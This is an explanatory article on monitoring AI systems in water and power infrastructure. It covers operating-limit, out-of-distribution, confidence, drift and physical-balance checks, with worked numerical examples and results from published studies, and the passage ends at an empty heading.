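# Using AI to monitor other AI systems in critical infrastructure

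## AI in infrastructure control and the parts of a monitoring system

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electric power, drinking water, sewage treatment and transport. The companies and public bodies that run these services have used computers to control pumps, valves and circuit breakers for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models that learn patterns from past data, to forecast demand, recommend settings and, in some places, adjust them directly. These models make mistakes, so operators run other software alongside them, sometimes also AI, to catch errors.

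A common proposal is to have an expert review any result that the checking software marks as suspect before anyone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on which errors the software can detect, how often it raises false alarms, how well the expert judges the case, and whether the plant can wait for the review.

### Levels of operational technology

Operational technology refers to the computers and devices that sense or control physical equipment. Unlike an error in an office spreadsheet, a wrong command to a valve can have physical effects before anyone corrects it.

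The Purdue Model, a long-standing scheme, sorts this equipment and the office networks above it into levels. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published in December 2025.

| Level | What sits there | An example of AI use |
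|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Sensor readings become training data for a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model on the controller looks for local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and screens for one process or line | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
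| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that store and manage data for a whole site | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for planning and management | A language model or AI agent helps to streamline office workflows |

CISA's table includes both established and potential uses of AI, so it shows where AI could fit but not what utilities currently run. Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which are software that can make decisions and start actions without waiting for a person, are also typical of levels 4 and 5. At lower levels, a wrong output can affect machinery more directly.

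### Advice and action in 2026

Some AI systems advise a person by giving a forecast or suggested setting, and the person decides what to do with it. Others act by sending their output to the equipment. CISA calls the first kind passive and the second active, and it urges caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

The documented uses of AI on the big American power grids are advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two machine-learning tools at ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Staff consult both when they analyse problems in the market. Khan, the chief strategy officer of PJM, which operates the grid for a large part of the eastern United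 States, ruled out "autonomous operation of the grid" in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) and wrote that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. The one tool that Khan names as already in use, HyperQ, helps staff review applications from projects that want to connect to the grid.

The utilities that deliver power and water to customers are harder to survey. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission already knew of models that predict outages and electricity use, and of AI that analyses drone images to manage vegetation. Its concerns included hallucinations, misconfiguration errors and "functional brittleness". But utilities also have a financial incentive to use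 AI. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reported the two US power companies' own figures, which were savings of $20 million from optimizing dispatch (the choice of which power plants run) and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting.

The clearest cases of AI controlling infrastructure directly come from South Korean waterworks. In May 2025 the city of Daejeon began full operation of an AI system that doses coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt particles clump together and settle out. The system tracks the water's cloudiness, acidity and temperature in real time and injects the chemical automatically, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. K-water, the national water company, writes in *AI Water Treatment Plant* that its AI plant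 "operates autonomously" and that a pilot at the Hwaseong works was completed in April 2022. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, in its summary of a presentation on Hwaseong, describes human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses as minimal.

K-water also sells the technology, so it has an interest in that description. In October 2026 it announced a contract for a plant in Hanoi, its second in Vietnam, according to the Korean news report *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026). Elsewhere, much of the activity is still preparation. The City of Busan planned to start building AI infrastructure for its waterworks in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029. In the United States, a Water Research Foundation project will test machine-learning control of disinfection with chloramine, a chlorine compound, at full scale, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead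 Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection*.

An AI system that officially only advises operators can end up controlling the infrastructure in practice. This happens when operators accept every recommendation without reviewing it.

### Five ways for the AI to go wrong

The discussion that follows uses a fictional water works, with invented numbers, as an example. The works adds chlorine to kill germs. An AI reads the flow, the temperature and the chlorine still present in the water after treatment, and recommends a dose every minute, or 1,440 times a day. One recommendation in 2,000 is harmful, meaning that if the dosing pump followed it, the water would leave the works with an unsafe amount of chlorine, either too little or too much.

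This AI is the monitored AI, meaning that something else watches its inputs, outputs or effects. It can fail in several ways without sabotage.

The simplest failure is bad sensor data. If dirt on the chlorine probe makes it read low, the AI will recommend more chlorine than the water needs, even though its calculation is correct. ERCOT has had this problem in its real-time electricity market, where a program calculates which generators should run and at what price. Its staff traced most pricing anomalies to erroneous input data. ERCOT acknowledged that the rule-based check in use in 2025 was slow and prone to error, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It was developing a detector that uses statistical tests and machine learning. This case involves market prices and a conventional dispatch program, but bad input data affects a learned model in the same way.

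Unfamiliar conditions can cause problems even when the sensors are accurate. If a storm washes mud into the reservoir, for example, the AI receives out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in its training. A careful developer states in advance the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its "operational design domain". Dangerous conditions are often rare, however, and CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in a training set. To address this in its own forecasts, ERCOT runs an additional model for some kinds of extreme weather.

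Drift is slower. A model that once fitted the plant gradually becomes less accurate as the works replaces its filters or the river warms over the years. CISA names changes to the production process as one cause. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid is changing, at times very fast.

An AI system can also make a wrong recommendation on familiar data, even when the sensor is clean, the weather is ordinary and nobody has altered the plant. A learned model only approximates the relation between its inputs and the right answer, and for some inputs the approximation is poor. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, adds a further difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that AI outputs typically vary even when the input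 stays the same. Language models can also make up plausible falsehoods, so CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

An AI agent can also make a mistaken plan. Suppose the water works lets an agent schedule maintenance, and the agent books the main chlorine pump for repair and the backup pump for inspection on the same day. Either booking would be routine by itself, but together they would leave the works unable to add chlorine. CISA recommends error-checking that keeps an agent's outputs within expected bounds, but a check applied to each booking separately would pass both.

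### Why people cannot check every output

One remedy is to have a person check each recommendation. The hypothetical works produces one every minute, day and night, so at thirty seconds each, the checks would take twelve hours of staff time a day. The checker would find no harm in 1,999 of every 2,000 recommendations.

Real systems can produce far more. Each of ERCOT's two tools issues a new forecast every hour, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for the next day and the next week. Each forecast contains 216 values, so the two tools produce more than 10,000 values a day, not counting the separate forecasts for individual batteries. There are also few people to check them. According to the Tokyo summary, Hwaseong has a staff of 25, working in teams of four, for a plant that can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. CIGRE, an international association of power-grid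 engineers, lists data overload and the rising mental load on operators among the problems that AI might ease. Asking operators to check everything the AI produces would put that load back on them.

More staff would not fully solve the problem either. A wrong chlorine dose looks like any other number, so to judge it a person needs to know what information the AI had, and that is often missing. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. Rao and colleagues list how much of the checking to automate among the field's open questions.

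### The monitoring chain

In practice, software checks everything and flags some of it for people to review. The process at the chlorine works runs as follows.

1. The monitored AI recommends a dose.
2. A monitor examines the recommendation, the data behind it or its effects. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a statistical test or another AI model, and it often produces a score for how unusual the case is.
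3. The works has chosen a threshold for that score.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the monitor raises a flag, a signal that the result may be wrong and needs attention.
5. The flag goes to an expert or, when there is no time for one, triggers a fallback: a simpler, trusted controller, setting or manual procedure that takes over from the AI.
6. Someone or something acts. The pump delivers the recommended dose, a corrected dose or the fallback's fixed dose.

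A recommendation without a flag skips the fifth step and goes straight to the pump. Nobody looks at it.

CISA gives an example from maintenance, in which an AI with read-only access to plant data predicts when equipment will need downtime. The monitor uses statistical process control, a technique from factory quality control that is far simpler than the AI it checks. This statistical method sets limits around the normal variation of a quantity and flags values outside them. A dashboard shows the outliers to operators, and a log records the time, inputs and outputs of every prediction for later analysis.

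Monitors also differ in whether they check the AI or the plant. A monitor can check the AI by, for instance, comparing the recommended dose with recent doses or testing whether the readings behind it make sense. It can check the plant by measuring the chlorine in the water that leaves the works. Checking the AI can give warning before the pump responds, whereas checking the plant gives warning only once the dose has reached the water. Plant checks also detect problems unrelated to the AI, such as a leaking chlorine line. People easily confuse the two kinds of monitoring because much of the AI in the table of levels monitors equipment. A model that looks for early signs of pump failure monitors the pump, but if its predictions guide decisions, it also needs a monitor of its own because it can be wrong. Rao and colleagues restrict the phrase "AI system monitoring" to measurements of the AI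 itself and the components that interact with it directly.

### Terms for a monitor's mistakes

Many monitors look for anomalies, meaning data or behaviour that differs from a learned or specified normal pattern. An anomaly is not always an error. For example, the right chlorine dose after a storm may be far above the usual one. A monitor that flags this dose has raised a false alarm, meaning it flagged a correct result. A missed fault is a wrong result that the monitor does not flag, such as a harmful chlorine dose that is well within the usual range.

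The base rate is the share of all results that are wrong, here one recommendation in 2,000. It depends on the monitored AI and its surroundings, so adjusting the monitor's threshold does not change it. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. When precision is low, most of the flags that the expert on duty reviews are false alarms. Precision does not account for missed faults, however. A monitor that raised only one flag in a year, and raised it correctly, would have perfect precision but would miss almost every harmful dose. CISA asks operators to know how many false alarms and missed faults to expect from an AI system, and to compare the false alarms with the base rate. This comparison matters because, at one error in 2,000, even a monitor that rarely raises a false alarm may raise more false alarms than correct ones.

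## Checking the AI's inputs, outputs and internal signals

The number of errors a monitor catches depends first on what it examines. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor, which check data in a fixed order. Operating-limit checks apply rules to the measured conditions around the AI. Out-of-distribution checks compare the AI's input with its training data. The third kind examines the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and the intermediate numbers it computes. The first two can stop a case before the AI has calculated anything, while the third can run only after the AI has processed at least part of the data.

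### Operating-limit checks

An operating-limit check tests whether each measured condition lies between a lower and an upper limit. The measurements often come from sensors that the AI does not use. If every reading is within its limits, the case goes on to the AI; otherwise, the monitor raises a flag and can report which limit was broken.

Suppose the developer of the chlorine AI designed it for water between 2 and 24 °C with cloudiness below 5 units. If the cloudiness meter reads 12 after a storm, the monitor flags the case, whatever dose the AI would have recommended. Rules like this are short and explicit, so engineers can verify and even certify them, which is much harder with a learned monitor.

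The rules cover only conditions that someone has specified and an instrument measures. Dario and colleagues worked on a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Its stated conditions included clear daylight and no fog, but their data contained no record of the weather, so their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle. Training data may also fall outside the stated conditions. About 36 percent of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used did, and the researchers removed them before training.

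A limit is also of little use without a plan for what to do when it is crossed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption behind it, a signal and its update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a named authority to resolve the event. The update rate is easy to overlook, but a cloudiness meter that reports once an hour could leave the chlorine AI working outside its limits for 59 recommendations before the next reading.

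### Out-of-distribution checks

An out-of-distribution check needs a summary of the training data. The simplest summary is a normal range for each input, and the monitor flags any value outside its range. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average while allowing for the way the readings usually move together:

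D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each reading varies and which readings tend to rise and fall together. The monitor raises a flag when the result, a single number, passes a threshold.

For two readings, the formula can be worked out by hand. If a and b are the readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread), and r is the correlation between the readings, then D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²). At the chlorine works, flow and temperature rise together because people use more water in hot weather. Their correlation might be, say, 0.8.

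- On a hot day with high flow, both readings are 2 standard deviations above average. D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4.
- On a cold day with equally high flow, the temperature is 2 standard deviations below average. D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40.

If the training readings follow a bell curve, about one in a hundred has a D² above 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 would pass the hot day and flag the cold one, when a burst main or a faulty flow meter might be the cause. Checking each reading separately, with limits at 3 standard deviations, would pass both days.

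Because an image has thousands of values, developers usually apply the distance to features, the intermediate numbers inside the AI. The version in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures the distance from a case's features to the average features of each category and keeps the smallest distance. Dario and colleagues would count this as a check on the AI's internal signals, because strange features may come from a strange input or from poor processing of an ordinary one.

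The distance score also depends on the features following a bell curve. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that it performed unevenly across image models because the overall size of the features varied too much to fit that curve. Rescaling every list of features to the same overall size improved detection consistently across 44 models. A distance score that works well with a utility's current model may therefore work less well with its replacement.

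Other monitors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data. It rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a version for autonomous ships that gives earlier warning by having one model predict the ship's next state and an autoencoder check whether that state is unfamiliar. The survey treats such detectors as only one part of monitoring, and an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer.

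### Checks on confidence, internal signals and outputs

Many AI models attach a confidence score to each answer. A monitor can compare the score with a threshold:

accept the answer f(x) if c(x) ≥ τ; otherwise flag it

Here x is the input, c(x) is the confidence and τ (tau) is the threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses the same rule in reverse, so the monitor accepts an answer when its score is at or below the threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of answers that the monitor accepts, and risk as the average error among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk.

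*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) shows this trade-off between accuracy and human review in a model that classifies events on a power grid. It measures accuracy by F1, which combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that the model reports. A perfect score is 1. Without a gate, the model scored 0.696. When a gate passed the 80 percent of cases that looked safest and sent the rest to people, F1 on the automated cases rose only to 0.700. Sending 37 percent to people raised it to 0.750, which is a useful gain, but a gate that strict would produce more than 530 reviews a day at the chlorine works.

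A model's confidence score comes from the same model that may be wrong, and neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Some monitors therefore run several models on the same input and measure how much their outputs differ. For example, the monitor passes the result if five dosing models recommend between 1.9 and 2.1 milligrams of chlorine per litre, but flags it if the recommendations range from 1.2 to 3.0. Other monitors record a model's internal signals when it answers correctly during training, then flag signals that don't fit that pattern.

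A consistency check puts the same question to the AI in different ways and compares the answers. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) tested one on a learned model of a sewage works. Operators propose a plan for pumping air into the tanks, and the model predicts whether it is safe. Too little air can cause a spike of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, and too much wastes energy. The monitor runs the model on the plan again, with the timeline divided at events such as a change in aeration, and rejects the model's approval if the two verdicts disagree.

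This prevented 93 of 187 approvals of plans that were unsafe for nitrous oxide. A version that repeatedly halved the timeline, regardless of events, prevented only 20. Simethy and colleagues did not rely on an out-of-distribution check alone because some unsafe plans closely resemble past operation and some unfamiliar plans are improvements.

The simplest output check requires no access to the model's internals. In CISA's maintenance example, statistical process control is used to monitor an AI's predictions of equipment downtime. CISA gives no figures, but suppose the predictions for a routine pump service average 6 hours with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Limits set at 3 standard deviations, as is usual in factories, would flag any prediction below 3 hours or above 9. CISA expects operators to start with fixed limits and move to more sophisticated anomaly detection as they gain experience.

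### A test of all three kinds on runway images

Dario and colleagues added one monitor of each kind to their runway detector, a small neural network that draws a box around the runway in an image. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that fitted the real runway too loosely. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

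The operating-limit monitor checked six measurements of the aircraft's position and angle. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. The internal monitor used a method called box abstraction, which recorded the range of the network's final internal values on training examples it answered correctly, then rejected any answer whose values fell outside that range.

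The researchers used three measures, each a share of all the images:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the AI was wrong and the monitor rejected the result.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the AI was wrong and the monitor accepted the result.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the AI was right and the monitor rejected the result.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the AI's total error rate, so the share of errors caught is the safety gain divided by that total. Precision is the safety gain divided by everything the monitor rejected, which is the safety gain plus the availability cost. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way.

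| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about 48 percent of the errors (9.7 / 20.2), and about 24 percent of the answers they rejected were wrong (9.7 / 40.8). The three kinds of monitor complemented one another, since their combined safety gain of 9.7 percent was not far below the sum of their separate gains, 12.7 percent. Their false alarms also added up, and the system rejected correct answers for nearly a third of all images.

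A monitor that rejected images at random would have a precision of about 20 percent, because the AI was wrong on that share of images. The operating-limit and out-of-distribution monitors did barely better than that, and only the internal monitor was clearly better than chance on ordinary images. The AI was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 percent when there was no monitor.

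In defence of the other two, an operating-limit check is supposed to reject a landing outside the stated conditions even if the AI finds the runway, but the availability cost counts this rejection as a loss. The out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple and was meant to detect damaged or degraded images.

A second experiment tested that purpose. The researchers corrupted the images in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise, which is random speckle), at three levels of severity. The experiment did not involve the operating-limit monitor, because the corruptions changed the images but not the position data.

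The out-of-distribution monitor stopped every error on speckled images, but largely because it rejected nearly every image. At the mildest level of speckling, the AI was wrong on 31.9 percent of the images, and the monitor rejected all of those along with nearly all the correct ones. With medium fog, the correctly answered images it rejected made up 58.7 percent of all images. The AI handled fog fairly well, but a monitor that examines only the input cannot take that into account.

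Frosted blur was the corruption that the monitors handled badly. At medium severity, the AI's error rate almost doubled, to 38.6 percent, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected only 19.4 percent of the images, about the same share as for clean images (19.1 percent). The blur had left the four image properties mostly within their normal ranges. Together with the internal monitor, the out-of-distribution monitor stopped errors on 11.2 percent of the images and let errors through on 27.5 percent.

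The internal monitor generally performed poorly on corrupted images. Under the heaviest speckle, the AI was wrong on 81.6 percent of the images, and the monitor stopped errors on only 4.7 percent. Dario and colleagues suggest that the monitor depends so closely on the AI that anything that disrupts the AI also disrupts the monitor. They recommend filtering out plainly abnormal inputs first, then using the internal monitor for finer judgements on the rest.

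They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. The exact figures come from tests of one small network with synthetic images and simple monitors, and a better monitor could improve on them. But a water or power company considering a monitor should ask for the same three measures, because "catches half of all errors" sounds much better when the reduction in availability is left out.

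### Adding up small deviations to detect drift

The runway monitors judged each image separately. Drift may never produce a single result odd enough to flag, so a monitor has to combine evidence over time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this with a running total. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, use this form:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − δ/2), with an alarm when Gₜ > h

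Sₜ is the latest value of the monitored quantity, and μ₀ is its normal average. δ is the size of the lasting shift the operator wants to detect. Gₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and cannot fall below it, and h is the alarm threshold. Subtracting half of δ at each step keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total.

The maintenance model's predictions normally average 6 hours. The operator wants to detect an upward shift of one hour, so each step subtracts 6.5. The alarm threshold is 4.

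| Pump service | Predicted hours | Prediction minus 6.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 (alarm) |

No prediction comes near the 9-hour limit, so the simple control limits would not flag any of them. But the running total passes 4 at the ninth service, five services after the shift began. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect a downward shift.

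*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) applies a related test to forecasts of the next day's electricity demand. The test accumulates evidence that the average daily error has shifted. On PJM data, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the change to 9 March, when the pandemic was beginning to cut demand. It estimated the drop at 3.89 gigawatts, over 4 percent of PJM's average load. A second alarm, on 22 June, dated the recovery to 2 June. In nine years of New England data, the detector raised 11 alarms, 8 of which matched documented events, including severe storms.

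A 27-day delay would be far too long for a chlorine dose. It did little harm here because the forecasting model already used its recent errors to correct its forecasts, and removing the detector left the accuracy almost unchanged. Nikseresht values the alarms because they show operators when demand shifted and by how much.

That work also shows a weakness of the basic test, which assumes that daily errors are independent. Forecast errors often persist. A model that overestimates demand today will probably do so tomorrow, and a running total then counts the same error several times. In simulations with strongly persistent errors and no real change, a detector that ignored persistence raised a false alarm after 75 days on average. Nikseresht's detector, which uses only the part of each error that earlier errors did not predict, never averaged less than 1,813 days before a false alarm.

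Poor calibration can also stop a monitor from raising alerts. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which describes a system that forecasts demand for cloud computing, reports that the system's drift detector at first never triggered. The level of error it treated as normal was too high because it was set from training data that included unusual periods with no load. The detector also had a safety margin of about 0.03, although errors typically exceeded the normal level by only about 0.005. An operator who sees no alerts can't tell whether the monitor is miscalibrated or the model hasn't drifted. Feeding the monitor data with a known shift would show whether it can detect drift.

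### Getting a measure of the actual error

In the pump example, the rising predictions might be right, because the pumps might be wearing out. The operator could check this by running the same test on the prediction errors, but only after each service, when the actual downtime is known. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that true answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Monitors then use substitutes, such as a change in the inputs (data drift) or in the predictions (label drift).

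These substitutes can miss concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. If the works switched to a weaker chlorine solution, it would need a larger dose at the same flow and temperature, but neither reading would show the change. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in small local power networks, recommends measuring the distance between datasets to detect data drift and tracking the prediction error to detect concept drift.

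Darabi and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. Their AI estimates how a radio signal in a mobile phone network changes on its way from the phone to the antenna. Phones regularly send reference signals that the network already knows. The monitor hides a quarter of these from the AI, has it estimate them from the rest, and compares the estimates with what the antenna received. This gives a running estimate of the AI's error without an outside source of correct answers.

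The researchers compared this direct check with two drift detectors in simulation. They set all three to a 5 percent false-alarm rate in one familiar environment, then tried them in others. A period counted as "harmful" if the AI's error was at least 1.5 times its normal level, and as "benign" if it was at most 1.2 times that level.

| What the monitor watched | Alarms in harmful periods | Alarms in benign periods |
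|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| The AI's internal signals | 58% | 34% |
| The AI's inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input monitor raised alarms almost as often when nothing was wrong as when the AI was failing. The internal-signal monitor flagged 59 percent of the periods in one environment that was new to the AI but caused it no difficulty. Averaging over five periods raised the false alarm rates of these two monitors to 60 and 53 percent, while the direct check detected 96 percent of failures with a false alarm rate of 8 percent.

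Even a direct check can measure the wrong error. Darabi and colleagues also let the monitor switch between the AI and a conventional method, using whichever had the lower average estimation error. In one series of tests, 33 to 39 percent of data blocks failed to decode with this switching, compared with 16 to 17 percent with the conventional method alone. The AI's errors were smaller on average but occurred where they did the most damage to decoding. The equivalent mistake at the chlorine works would be to track the average dosing error instead of how often the dose is unsafe.

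Where no reference signal exists, an operator can still obtain the true answer in some cases. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to a standard task in power grids. Operators, or an AI controller, must keep the grid in a state where losing any one line would not overload another. Running a full calculation for every line after every action is too slow, so the software uses a quick approximation to score the danger of each possible failure and skips the full calculation for those with low scores.

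Manoharan used past data to set the score threshold, aiming for overloads in at most 15 percent of the skipped cases. When the load on the grid increased, that share reached 50 to 86 percent on two of the three test networks. No other threshold would have worked on the largest network, where 97 percent of the failures that would have caused an overload under the higher load received a score indicating no overload.

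The remedy is to run the full calculation on a small random sample of cases at every decision, including cases with low scores. The software uses this sample to set the threshold, allowing for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If the sample shows that the score has become useless, the software checks every case. On all three networks, overloads among the skipped cases stayed within the 15 percent target, and the method avoided 29 to 75 percent of the full calculations. Manoharan offers it as a screening tool, not as a replacement for the full calculations where the rules require a check of every line.

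A chemist at the chlorine works could likewise check some recommendations at random, whether or not they were flagged. But random checks work best when errors are common, and only one recommendation in 2,000 there is harmful.

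## Checking the behaviour of the physical plant

An operator can also monitor the plant itself. Every dose the chlorine AI recommends eventually changes something physical, such as the speed of a pump or the amount of chlorine in the water. A detector that measures flows, tank levels, voltages or valve positions can pick up these effects without any access to the AI, but only after they have begun. It works the same way whether a neural network, a simple controller or a person made the decision.

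### A balance check on a tank

Water does not appear or vanish, so the level in a tank must follow from the flows into and out of it:

expected level change = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Suppose the water works stores treated water in a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres. Water enters at 120 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 90. Over ten minutes the tank should gain 5 cubic metres, which would raise the level by 10 centimetres. If the gauge shows a rise of only 4 centimetres, 3 cubic metres are missing.

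Some disagreement is normal. If each flow meter is accurate to 2 percent, the two errors could add up to 0.7 cubic metres in ten minutes, or 1.4 centimetres of level. If the gauge is accurate to half a centimetre, the two level readings could add another centimetre. The works might therefore set its threshold at 2.4 centimetres, and a gap of 6 centimetres would raise a flag. A leak of 3 cubic metres an hour would produce a gap of only 1 centimetre and would not be flagged. Waiting longer or using a cumulative-sum test might not help, because a constant error in a flow meter builds up in the same way as a leak.

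Power engineers can apply the same idea to a junction in a circuit, where the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes detectors based on physical equations as best suited to systems that follow the laws of physics closely, such as power grids. Building one requires a strong understanding of the plant, but operators are then less likely to need extra help to diagnose a fault.

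A balance check can miss a bad decision by an AI because it only tests whether the readings agree with one another. Suppose the AI wrongly speeds up the outlet pump to 180 cubic metres an hour. The level falls by 20 centimetres in ten minutes, as the formula predicts, so the check raises no alarm while the tank empties. The check can reveal a faulty meter that has given the AI wrong readings, but to catch a bad decision based on accurate readings, the works also needs limits on the level or a model of how the tank normally behaves.

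### Two learned detectors on a test plant

Learned detectors build a model of normal behaviour from past data. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), this approach suits industrial plants because their normal behaviour is repetitive and their readings are correlated. Normal data is also easier to collect than a varied set of attack examples.

Much of the research uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its six stages take in raw water, add chemicals, filter the water, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, force the water through a fine membrane and store it. The most widely studied dataset, from 2015, records 51 sensors and actuators every second for eleven days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers attacked it 41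 times during the other four, for example by opening a valve or replacing a tank-level reading with a false one. *GiBy* (Venugopalan and Adepu, 2025) notes that five of these attacks had no physical effect.

None of the 41 events was an unintentional error by an AI, but some had the same effects as one. For example, a pump that runs at the wrong time affects a tank in the same way regardless of who or what started it. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether a detector flags unusual plant behaviour, but not to estimate how often a real AI would cause such behaviour.

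In *WaXAI* (2024), Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu tested two detectors on this data. The first, ECOD (Empirical Cumulative distribution-based Outlier Detection), compares each reading with its own history. In simplified form, its score is:

score = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − … − ln(pₙ)

Each p is the share of past readings at least as extreme as the current one, counted on the same side of the distribution. Suppose 40 percent of past tank levels, 30 percent of past flows and 0.1 percent of past pressures were at least as high as the current readings. The three terms are 0.9, 1.2 and 6.9, so the score is 9.0. If all three readings were at their medians, the score would be 2.1.

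Because ECOD scores each reading separately, it can overlook an unusual combination, such as high flow on a cold day at the chlorine works. It would score that day no higher than a hot day with the same flow, if the two temperatures were equally extreme.

The second detector, DeepSVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description), examines the readings together. A neural network turns each record into a short list of numbers, which is the position of a point in an abstract space. Training adjusts the network so that normal records land close to a fixed centre. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

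score = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Here x is the record, φ(x) is the network's output and c is the centre. With a centre at (1, 1), a record that lands at (1.3, 0.6) scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A record that lands at (4, 5) scores 9 + 16 = 25, and a threshold of 1 would flag it. The distance alone does not show which reading caused the trouble.

Both detectors trained quickly, partly because they used little data. Venugopalan and Adepu report that each stage's training set covered about 24 minutes, or 1,440 records. That is 0.3 percent of the 495,000 normal records available, and a sample this short may miss many of the plant's ordinary states.

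Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports that at least one of the two detectors flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. ECOD flagged more attacks but raised more false alarms, while DeepSVDD was more precise and caught attacks that ECOD missed. The researchers recommended running both, which improves coverage but, as with the runway monitors, gives the operator both detectors' false alarms.

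If the count of 40 detections out of 41 attacks is accurate, the detectors flagged at least four attacks that had no physical effect. They may have responded to altered readings, or false alarms may have coincided with those attacks. Either way, the count is weak evidence that the detectors would catch 98 percent of events that harm a plant.

### Explanations for the operator

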